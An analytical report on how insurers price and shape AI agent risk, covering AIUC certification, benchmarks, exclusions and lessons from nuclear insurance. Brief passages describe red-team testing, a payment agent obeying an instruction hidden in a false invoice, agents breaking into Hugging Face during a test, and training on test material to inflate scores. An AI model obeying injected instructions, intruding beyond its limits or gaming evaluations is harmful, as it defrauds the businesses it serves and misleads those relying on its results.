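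If such a change raised the miss rate to 6.5 percent, the system would miss 650 parts and the insurer would pay $300,000. An insurer that estimated a 1 in 20 chance of this each year would add $15,000 to its expected payments, far more than the $650 from the test. So even here, much of the premium can depend on how stable the insurer judges the system to be.

The insurer does not need to prove that any safety practice works. If two sellers have the same results and equally stable systems, they can pay the same premium even if only one keeps a risk register. A safeguard that lowers the miss rate will also lower the premium. A system could meet a guarantee on missed defects by rejecting every part, so the factory would also need a limit on false alarms.

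### Harms that an error rate does not capture

Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, low-severity events. An AI system with a low average error rate can still make a few very expensive mistakes. Suppose a company's payment agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and is guaranteed to process 99.9 percent of them correctly. It could pay 50 false invoices of $40,000 each, losing $2 million, without breaking the guarantee.

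A past error rate is also a poor guide when criminals change their methods. It is of no use for an event such as the Hugging Face break-in, which had no earlier record of similar cases. A guarantee between a seller and its customer does not by itself compensate other people the system harms.

Munich Re sells separate policies for some of these harms, including discrimination and copyright infringement. These policies cover legal claims, so the insurer can't price them from an error rate alone. It also has to predict how often people will sue and how much they will win.

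### Certification and cover from AIUC

AIUC combines its AIUC-1 standard with tests and liability insurance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says an applicant first chooses which agents to have assessed, usually starting with the riskiest. A certificate may therefore cover only some of a company's agents, and an insurer would need to check which ones.

VentureBeat reports that AIUC sets prices after trying to break a system thousands of times. The testers try to make an agent leak data, invent information or act dangerously. According to Fortune (2025), the price reflects how safe the system is, and the insurance covers harm such as an agent exposing customers' personal information or misquoting tax rules. AIUC advertises coverage of up to $50 million.

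*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes AIUC-1 as performance-based, because an agent must reach certain benchmarks in quarterly tests to be certified. But without a published pass mark for unauthorised tool calls, an outsider can't tell how demanding that test is. Three of the paper's authors, including Trout, disclose that they work for AIUC.

They also propose a pricing formula, which can be written as:

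premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance that the agent fails each time it acts, and exposure is how much the company uses the agent. The accumulation factor accounts for cases where one cause harms many customers at once.

Suppose an agent makes 50,000 payments a year, and each payment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a $40,000 fraud. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. With a system factor of 0.9 for good safeguards, a sector factor of 1.2, an accumulation factor of 1.1 and a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is $26,400. Without the reduction for safeguards, it would be about $29,300.

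The co-authors acknowledge that it can be hard to quantify how much a system's features affect losses. An insurer could also count the same safeguard twice. If testers measured the 1 in 100,000 rate with the safeguards switched on, that rate already includes their benefit, and applying the factor of 0.9 would count it again.

Trout and his co-authors recommend discounts for AI safeguards, and suggest larger ones for systems such as CaMeL than for filters that a creative attacker can get around. But their examples of existing discounts come from cyber insurance and from nuclear insurance, where premiums vary by up to about 40 percent based on engineering safety reports. They give no example of an AI insurer offering a set discount for a named safeguard.

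There also appears to be no published evidence that companies with an AIUC-1 certificate, or with better scores in AIUC's tests, have fewer or smaller claims. The co-authors expect insurers to learn which tests predict losses, and which controls reduce them, during a first stage of frequent audits. Their case for pricing by test scores is therefore a reasonable forecast that has not yet been confirmed by claims data.

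### Other tests, questions and lawsuits

Armilla also evaluates customers' AI systems. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 AI insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. It reports that Armilla launched its liability cover in April 2025 with backing from other insurers, and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. Armilla also offers a product warranty that AI companies can use to reassure customers. The paper does not explain how Armilla turns a system's test results into a price.

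Other underwriters ask how a company governs its AI. Chubb, a large insurer, advises companies to document who is responsible for AI and to check their suppliers before renewing their insurance. Leung and colleagues name Beazley and Chaucer as leaders in covering third-party claims related to AI, a market where underwriters increasingly demand documented controls against bias. As with other process rules, underwriters must judge for themselves how much these requirements reduce claims.

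The questions that Trout and his co-authors suggest are more closely tied to what an agent can do. Underwriters would ask whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person oversees it and who can stop it. The co-authors also mention the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- reading content from untrusted sources
- seeing private data
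- communicating with outsiders or making important changes inside the company

The agent in the false-invoice example has all three, since it reads outsiders' invoices, has access to the company's accounts and moves money. Requiring a person to make the payments would stop the attack at the last step.

Underwriters could check an agent's permissions fairly easily, and they have a good technical reason to expect the rule to help. But Leung and colleagues found that public insurance products do not appear to price this kind of configuration directly. Insurers may therefore be overlooking one of the better candidates for a premium credit.

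Insurers can also use lawsuits to estimate losses. The Royal Gazette reports that an executive of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked at an industry event whether insurers should study lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Testudo, a specialist backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, uses data on AI litigation. It began selling AI liability cover in January 2026.

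Court records can help an insurer estimate the cost of a claim. They are less useful for estimating how often claims occur, because they omit companies that used AI without being sued. If 20 companies are sued in a year, the rate is 2 percent among 1,000 companies using similar systems, but 0.2 percent among 10,000. To price a safeguard, the insurer would also need to know which of the companies using these systems had it.

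A court decision can also change the risk for many companies at once. In a nationwide case, plaintiffs argue that Workday is directly liable for discrimination caused by the hiring software it supplies. If courts accept this argument, suppliers of similar software could face many more claims even if their systems haven't changed.

### Gallagher Re's criticism of AI tests

In June 2026, Gallagher Re warned that common tests of AI models do not suit underwriting. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises five problems that the broker identified:

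- Tests measure how well a model performs, but a model with a high score can still behave inconsistently or invent facts.
- Developers increasingly train models on test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike.
- The tests don't show whether many customers' systems could fail at the same time.
- People can give an AI system an effectively unlimited range of inputs, which fixed safeguards can't cover.

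High scores also make it hard to tell models apart. Gallagher Re gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet scoring about 98 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. If two insured companies use models that score 98 and 97 percent, the difference is almost no help in predicting which company is more likely to have a costly failure.

Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, said in Reinsurance News that insurers need to know "how models fail, how often they fail", and whether failures could be correlated. He criticizes current testing methods but argues that testing will be a critical foundation for AI insurance. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that until those methods improve, reinsurers may charge extra for uncertainty instead of for a known risk.

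This criticism applies most strongly to general tests of a model. It applies less to aiSure, where the insurer uses results from the customer's own work, and to AIUC, which tests the agent a company plans to use. But testing each customer separately doesn't show how likely their AI systems are to fail together, which could matter more to the insurer than any one customer's error rate.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $2 million claim. It can expect 10 claims a year and, if the claims are independent, would very rarely have more than 20. If 300 of those customers use the same model and one defect causes a claim from each, the insurer owes $600 million. The risk is realistic because, according to Trout and his co-authors, three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business use.

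Insurers have to rely more on what a developer tells them when they and their independent testers can't use a model. Anthropic, for example, initially gave only selected partners access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and his co-authors cite an estimate that silent cover made up more than 90 percent of the exposure to agents in March 2026. Insurers carrying this risk may not know which customers use agents, let alone which safeguards they have.

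Underwriters may also be too optimistic about how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed it adequately, but in a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

One response is to exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They cover systems trained on data that can create content or responses. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives a description from Verisk, which owns the office:

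| Form | What the insurer no longer covers when it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation, so a claim like the one the solar company Wolf River Electric brought against Google could fall within it. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the company wants at least $110 million because Google's AI search summaries allegedly contained false statements about it.

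The standard exclusions would make little difference to the false invoice, because general liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people. A company that lost $40,000 would claim on its crime or cyber policy. W.R. Berkley's broader exclusion affects other kinds of liability insurance. Leung and colleagues judged that it would exclude 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. They judged that the standard wording would exclude three if read narrowly, but warn that courts could read it more broadly.

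By July, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' AI exclusion forms, according to Trout and his co-authors. That figure doesn't show how many insurers had applied or how many customers had lost cover. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Jergler he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected this to become clearer as customers renewed their policies.

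Insurers exclude AI for two main reasons. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one faulty system can turn a single mistake into thousands of similar claims, as when an AI inspection system approves an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. Insurers also have little loss history to use in pricing this risk, according to Lyons. Lam adds that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a company at all.

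These are reasonable grounds for limiting cover, but a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike. A company can't regain its cover by limiting the payments its AI agent can make or by improving its test results. The insurer also stops collecting the data on AI claims that could help it learn which precautions work.

Trout and his co-authors prefer explicit AI cover with narrower exclusions, including one for losses caused by failures at the company that supplies the model. That exclusion would limit the insurer's losses from one defect affecting many customers, but could lead to disputes. If an AI agent obeys an instruction hidden in a false invoice, the supplier's model has arguably failed, but the customer may also have given the agent too much freedom to make payments. The insurer would need detailed logs to decide which failure caused the loss.

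In the autumn of 2026, insurers continued both to exclude AI risks and to offer new cover for them. In November, Lucas described AI exclusions spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026). The same month, the insurer Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

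## Whether insurers should reward measures not yet proven

An insurer can reasonably give a small credit for a safeguard that might not work. Suppose a payment agent has expected claims of $20,000 a year. Engineers think a new filter has a 30 percent chance of halving those claims and a 70 percent chance of doing nothing. The filter's expected saving is 0.3 × $10,000, or $3,000 a year, so the insurer could give a credit of up to that amount without losing money on average. If the insurer treated the filter as proven and gave a credit of $10,000, it would lose $7,000 a year on average.

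The size of the credit is only part of the problem, because a reward also changes what customers do.

### How a reward can backfire

Customers may spend their safety budget on whatever the insurer can most easily check. Suppose two measures would each cost a large company $15,000 a year. A detailed risk register prevents no losses, while having staff phone suppliers to confirm new bank accounts prevents $30,000 of insured losses. If the insurer gives a $20,000 credit for the register, the company gains $5,000 and the insurer loses $20,000. The same credit for the phone calls would leave the insurer $10,000 better off.

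A certificate can also make people take more risk. Suppose an agent that makes 50,000 payments a year has an expected fraud loss of $20,000. A company that trusts the agent's certificate might let it make 200,000 payments, which would raise the expected loss to $80,000 even though the agent is no worse. Weil compares AI certifiers with the credit-rating agencies discredited by the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers chose which agency would rate their securities, which pressured the agencies to be lenient.

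An early standard can become hard to replace. Under negligence law, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, and Trout notes that in practice courts often judge this by comparing the company with others in its industry. If one insurer covers the whole industry, a better safeguard could increase the insurer's costs by making every customer without it look negligent. Trout concludes that such an insurer would help customers meet the existing standard but would have less reason to raise it.

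Finally, an insurer can reduce what it pays without reducing harm. The lawyers whom cyber insurers supply sometimes keep safeguards out of incident records. According to Trout, they have also stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. This may save the insurer money on a lawsuit, but it makes the weakness harder for the company to fix.

### Where Schwarcz and Wolff's argument holds

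Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers are unlikely to make most AI systems safer. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how much the losses cost.
2. They cannot easily assess how well a customer controls its AI.
3. Nobody has established which safeguards work best, so insurers may require the wrong ones.
4. Insurers will therefore tend to limit their customers' liability without reducing the risk of harm.

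Insurers lack data on some AI harms more than others. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could collect good records on crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. But if a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, they say, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Trout replies that testers can try to break a working AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. However, these tests don't measure how often criminals attack.

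Insurers can also check some safeguards more easily than others. An underwriter can confirm a payment limit by looking at the payment software. Judging whether a developer has trained a model well would require experts, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that most insurers don't employ them.

Schwarcz and Wolff see little consensus on safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red teaming. Their view is too pessimistic about payment limits and other restrictions on what an agent can do, because engineers understand why these work. It is fair for safeguards that depend on a model's behaviour and for measures against catastrophes. Trout, Dattani and Kvist concede much of this in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, writing that good risk models for frontier AI are missing and that insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour without them. Dattani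 and Kvist founded AIUC, where Trout works.

The conclusion goes further than the earlier steps support. An insurer that doesn't know which safeguards work can still leave part of each loss with the customer, which gives the customer a reason to find out. It can also refuse to cover an AI agent with access to large sums. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that regulators choosing AI safeguards face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

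### Whether insurers could learn by comparing customers

Insurers could require an unproven safeguard for some customers, compare their losses with those of others, and keep the requirement only if it helped. Car insurance offers some evidence that this can work. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer still when monitored, so the study could separate the effect of monitoring from the drivers' existing carefulness.

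But competing insurers each have little reason to pay for such research. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and shows ten insurers how to save $500,000 each. The industry gains $3 million, but the insurer that ran the trial loses $1.5 million. Its competitors can require the same safeguard or offer lower prices to customers who already have it. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

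### What crude premiums can achieve

Even crude premiums could discourage companies from expanding risky uses of AI too fast, as Trout argues. Suppose an insurer charges $400 for every 1,000 payments an agent makes. A company that doubles its payments from 50,000 to 100,000 a year would pay $40,000 instead of $20,000, so it would have to consider whether the extra payments were worth the risk.

But the company would pay the same $40,000 if it then added a check that stopped nearly all fraud. Crude premiums also don't reflect risks that grow faster than sales. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test at OpenAI, so a premium based on OpenAI's revenue or number of customers would not have reflected the danger. Weil suggests that insurers also consider how much computing power a developer uses in training, how its models perform in safety evaluations and how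 widely it deploys them. Computing power would reflect some of the risk from research, but it measures scale and gives little information about containment.

### Whether large exposure leads insurers to study causes

When a new risk is small, insurers often sell limited cover and learn about it from the claims that follow. Trout argues that this approach is too dangerous for catastrophes. An insurer that could lose billions has a strong reason to work out how a disaster might happen, as insurers already do for hurricanes using computer models.

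Studies of pollution insurance support part of this argument. According to Trout, insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made pollution worse or reduced it only slightly, while insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. But engineers already understood how tanks corrode and leak, so insurers could require specific precautions.

A large exposure also doesn't change an insurer's behavior if the insurer hasn't noticed it. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers may be similarly exposed to AI through silent cover, where policies neither explicitly include nor exclude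 AI risks.

### Checking the nuclear estimate

Nuclear power is Trout's main example of insurers managing a catastrophic risk with very little data. He reports that they estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while the government estimated one in 20,000. He adds that later accident data supported the insurers' estimate.

The insurers did not publish the 1 in 400 figure. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) inferred it from premiums in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Before adjustments for investment income and refunds, their formula was:

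yearly chance of a maximum loss = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from maximum claims / maximum payout

Property insurance on a reactor had a premium of $1 million to $1.75 million a year. Expenses took 30 percent of the premium, maximum claims accounted for 75 percent of losses, and the maximum payout was $300 million. These numbers imply that the chance of a maximum claim in a given year was between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327. After making similar calculations for liability insurance and adjusting the results, Chernick and colleagues settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

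Trout dates the insurers' accuracy to "at least as early as the 1970s", but these were 1981 premiums, set after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By then American light-water reactors, the usual commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one accident severe enough to close a reactor permanently. For the larger reactors alone, the record was one in 416 reactor-years. The insurers could have reached roughly 1 in 400 by dividing accidents by reactor-years. The 75 percent in the formula also came from loss records dominated by Three Mile Island.

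A better test would use premiums from before the accident. Chernick and colleagues mention an estimate of 1 in 1,700 that another researcher derived from premiums in 1973, though they doubt his method. If that estimate is right, insurers expected accidents much more often than the government did, but only about a quarter as often as the figure Trout uses implies.

The official estimate came from NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which covered accidents in which the reactor core melts. A property insurer could owe its maximum payout even if the core didn't melt, so Chernick and colleagues warn that the two figures are not strictly comparable. The study also gave a range of about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the true rate of accidents like Three Mile Island had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one in 517 reactor-years would have been 2.6 percent. At 1 in 4,000, it would have been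 about 12 percent.

The table compares estimates made over 25 years.

| Source of the estimate | Type of accident | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Government poll of experts, 1957 | Loss of coolant with failed emergency cooling and containment | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Premiums, 1973 | Large nuclear accident | 1 in 1,700 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | Core melting | 1 in 20,000 |
| Premiums, 1981 | Maximum or major insurance loss | About 1 in 400 |
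| Study of near misses, 1982 | Severe core damage | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| Nuclear industry's reply, 1982 | Severe core damage | About 1 in 17,600 to 1 in 6,700 |

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the 1957 poll and quotes the government's admission that nobody knew the true probability. The near-miss study reported in NRC (1982) supports the insurers' figure, but it also counted Three Mile Island. In a reply described in NRC (1983), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body, said the study's estimate was thirty times too high. INPO gave credit for repairs made after the accidents, so its lower figure partly reflects reactors that had become safer.

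Insurers can also charge a high premium because they are uncertain about the risk. Chernick and colleagues saw no obvious reason for nuclear insurers to charge extra for uncertainty, but could not rule it out. Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for catastrophic AI cover. If expenses took 30 percent of the premium and every claim were for the full limit, the same method would imply that each developer would cause such a loss about once every 14 to 24 years. The price more likely reflects insurers' uncertainty than an expectation of such frequent losses.

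The comparison also weakens Trout's case for studying causes. The *Reactor Safety Study* was a detailed causal model that traced how combinations of failures could lead to a meltdown. According to the NRC's history of the study, it took three years and $3 million, but limited data made its results uncertain, and its summary presented them too confidently. If the insurers were more accurate, a causal model may not have been the reason.

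### What nuclear insurers inherited

Private insurers and power companies were reluctant to take on nuclear risk until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The law limited the industry's liability and led insurers to form a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Today each reactor site has $500 million of private liability cover, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The total available after an accident is more than $16 billion, of which private insurers carry about 3 percent.

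ANI's *Engineering for Safety* explains that its engineers inspect the sites, recommend improvements and collect information for setting prices. Trout describes how inspectors turn their findings into an engineering rating factor, which can add surcharges to a site's basic premium. This factor tends to match the regulator's reports and INPO's safety index, which suggests that ANI can tell better plants from worse ones but doesn't show that the surcharges made any plant safer.

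In 1981 Chernick and colleagues reported that liability premiums varied mainly with a reactor's size and location. A large reactor near a city cost more to insure because an accident there could do more damage. This supports Trout's claim that insurers can manage a risk with crude premiums, but the reactor premiums did little to reward careful operators.

The insurers could also draw on a great deal of engineering. A reactor heats water under pressure, and engineers had used written codes for pressure equipment for decades before the first commercial reactors. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial account of how the pools set prices, lists boiler, machinery and fire inspections among their expenses. It gives the pools' own record of large losses no weight until they had collected more than $12 million in premiums over 20 years, and never more than half the weight after that. The pools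 therefore had to base much of their pricing on something other than their own claims.

These older codes did not cover every way a reactor could fail. At Three Mile Island, the cooling system lost its water supply and a relief valve stuck open. A relief valve protects a boiler by releasing pressure, but if it sticks open in a reactor, it can drain the cooling water.

Trout says serious incidents at American reactors have since fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The NRC and INPO inspected the same plants during those years, and ANI says its inspections supplement theirs. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. The drop in incidents is good evidence that the partnership worked, but it can't show how much the insurers contributed. AI insurers would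 start without equally mature engineering codes or an established inspection system.

### How shared incident records could test safeguards

AI insurers might be able to learn about severe failures before many have happened by studying near misses. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992) describes a method for doing this with nuclear reactors. Analysts estimate the chance that each near miss would have become a severe accident, add up these chances, and divide the total by the years of operation to estimate the accident rate.

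Suppose companies report 20 near misses in 10,000 agent-years, and each had a 5 percent chance of causing a severe loss. The estimated rate is 20 × 0.05 / 10,000, or one severe loss in 10,000 agent-years. If the true chance was 0.5 percent, the rate would be a tenth as high. The nuclear studies disagreed thirtyfold, which shows how much such judgements can matter.

The same reports could provide evidence about safeguards if they recorded what prevented a loss in each near miss. If payment limits prevented the loss in 15 of the 20, insurers would have a good reason to study payment limits further. They would also need to know how many agents had such limits and how often the limits failed.

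CSIS wants NIST to run its proposed incident database and to model it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of safety problems in American aviation. CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report AI incidents. They argue that cyber incident reporting could have started twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data. Compulsory reporting would capture more of the incidents that companies would prefer to hide, but only those they detect.

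### Trout's case for a mutual

Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. He would prefer them to get it from a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, and would encourage them to form one. He would not let them meet the requirement through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If the developers failed to cooperate, the government could make existing insurers form a joint pool.

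A mutual would reduce the free-rider problem, because all of its owners would benefit from research that reduced losses. Developers could also lend it engineers who understand the technology. Nuclear operators own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, says NEIL has a specialised loss-prevention department supported by nuclear engineers. After a large loss, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, a power it has never used.

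That power would matter for a small AI mutual. Suppose five developers each bought $2 billion of cover for $120 million a year. If one caused a $2 billion loss in the first year, the mutual would have collected only $600 million in premiums. It could raise up to $4.8 billion more by charging the other four ten times their annual premium, assuming they could pay.

A mutual with five members could not learn much from claims, because it would collect five policy-years of data a year and testing a single safeguard can take tens of thousands of them. It would have to rely on tests, near misses and its members' willingness to share embarrassing information with competitors.

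The members might also prefer a low standard that all of them could meet. Trout argues that no single developer would control the board, but this wouldn't help if all the developers wanted the same weak rule. He therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it followed industry practice. A mutual would then have to pay for accidents that a weak standard failed to prevent, up to the limit of its cover.

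### Who should check developers

Weil objects to proposals such as CSIS's for licensed verification organisations because developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but they would then need much of the expertise they had hoped the verifiers would provide.

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let insurers check their safety themselves or hire specialists to do it. An insurer that approved an unsafe developer would have to pay the resulting claims. This would give it a better reason to be accurate than a verifier paid by the developer has, but wouldn't show which safeguards work. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may also underprice policies to win customers and gather data.

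Insurers have less incentive to reward safeguards against the largest disasters. If a policy has a $2 billion limit, the insurer pays the same whether the damage is $2 billion or $50 billion, so it gains nothing from a safeguard that only makes the worst disasters smaller. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks. He proposes public oversight for them, along with rules that would make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them.

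### What legal protection a certificate should give

Lawmakers have proposed giving verification different legal effects. Weil describes three approaches:

- Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a pilot lasting several years, in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.
- California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards.
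- The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

The difference matters most if the standard turns out not to reduce harm. Suppose a certified developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, so its expected liability without legal protection is $1 million a year. A safeguard that the standard doesn't require would halve the risk and cost $300,000 a year. The next table shows whether adding it would save the developer money.

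| Effect of the certificate in court | Liability saved by the extra safeguard | Worth $300,000 to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | Yes |
| Reduces the chance of being held liable by a fifth | $400,000 | Yes |
| Reduces the chance of being held liable by half | $250,000 | No |
| Prevents all liability | $0 | No |

Connecticut's approach is safer than a complete shield while the standard is unproven, but its effect depends on how much weight courts give the certificate. If they treat it as near-conclusive, developers will have little financial reason to do more than the standard requires.

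A shield would also hide evidence that the standard had failed. Suppose certified and uncertified developers cause equal harm, but people harmed by certified developers can't sue. Liability insurers would receive claims only against the uncertified ones. Their records would make the certificate look highly effective, and they might give a larger premium credit for it. To avoid this mistake, they would need records of all harm, including harm that nobody could sue over.
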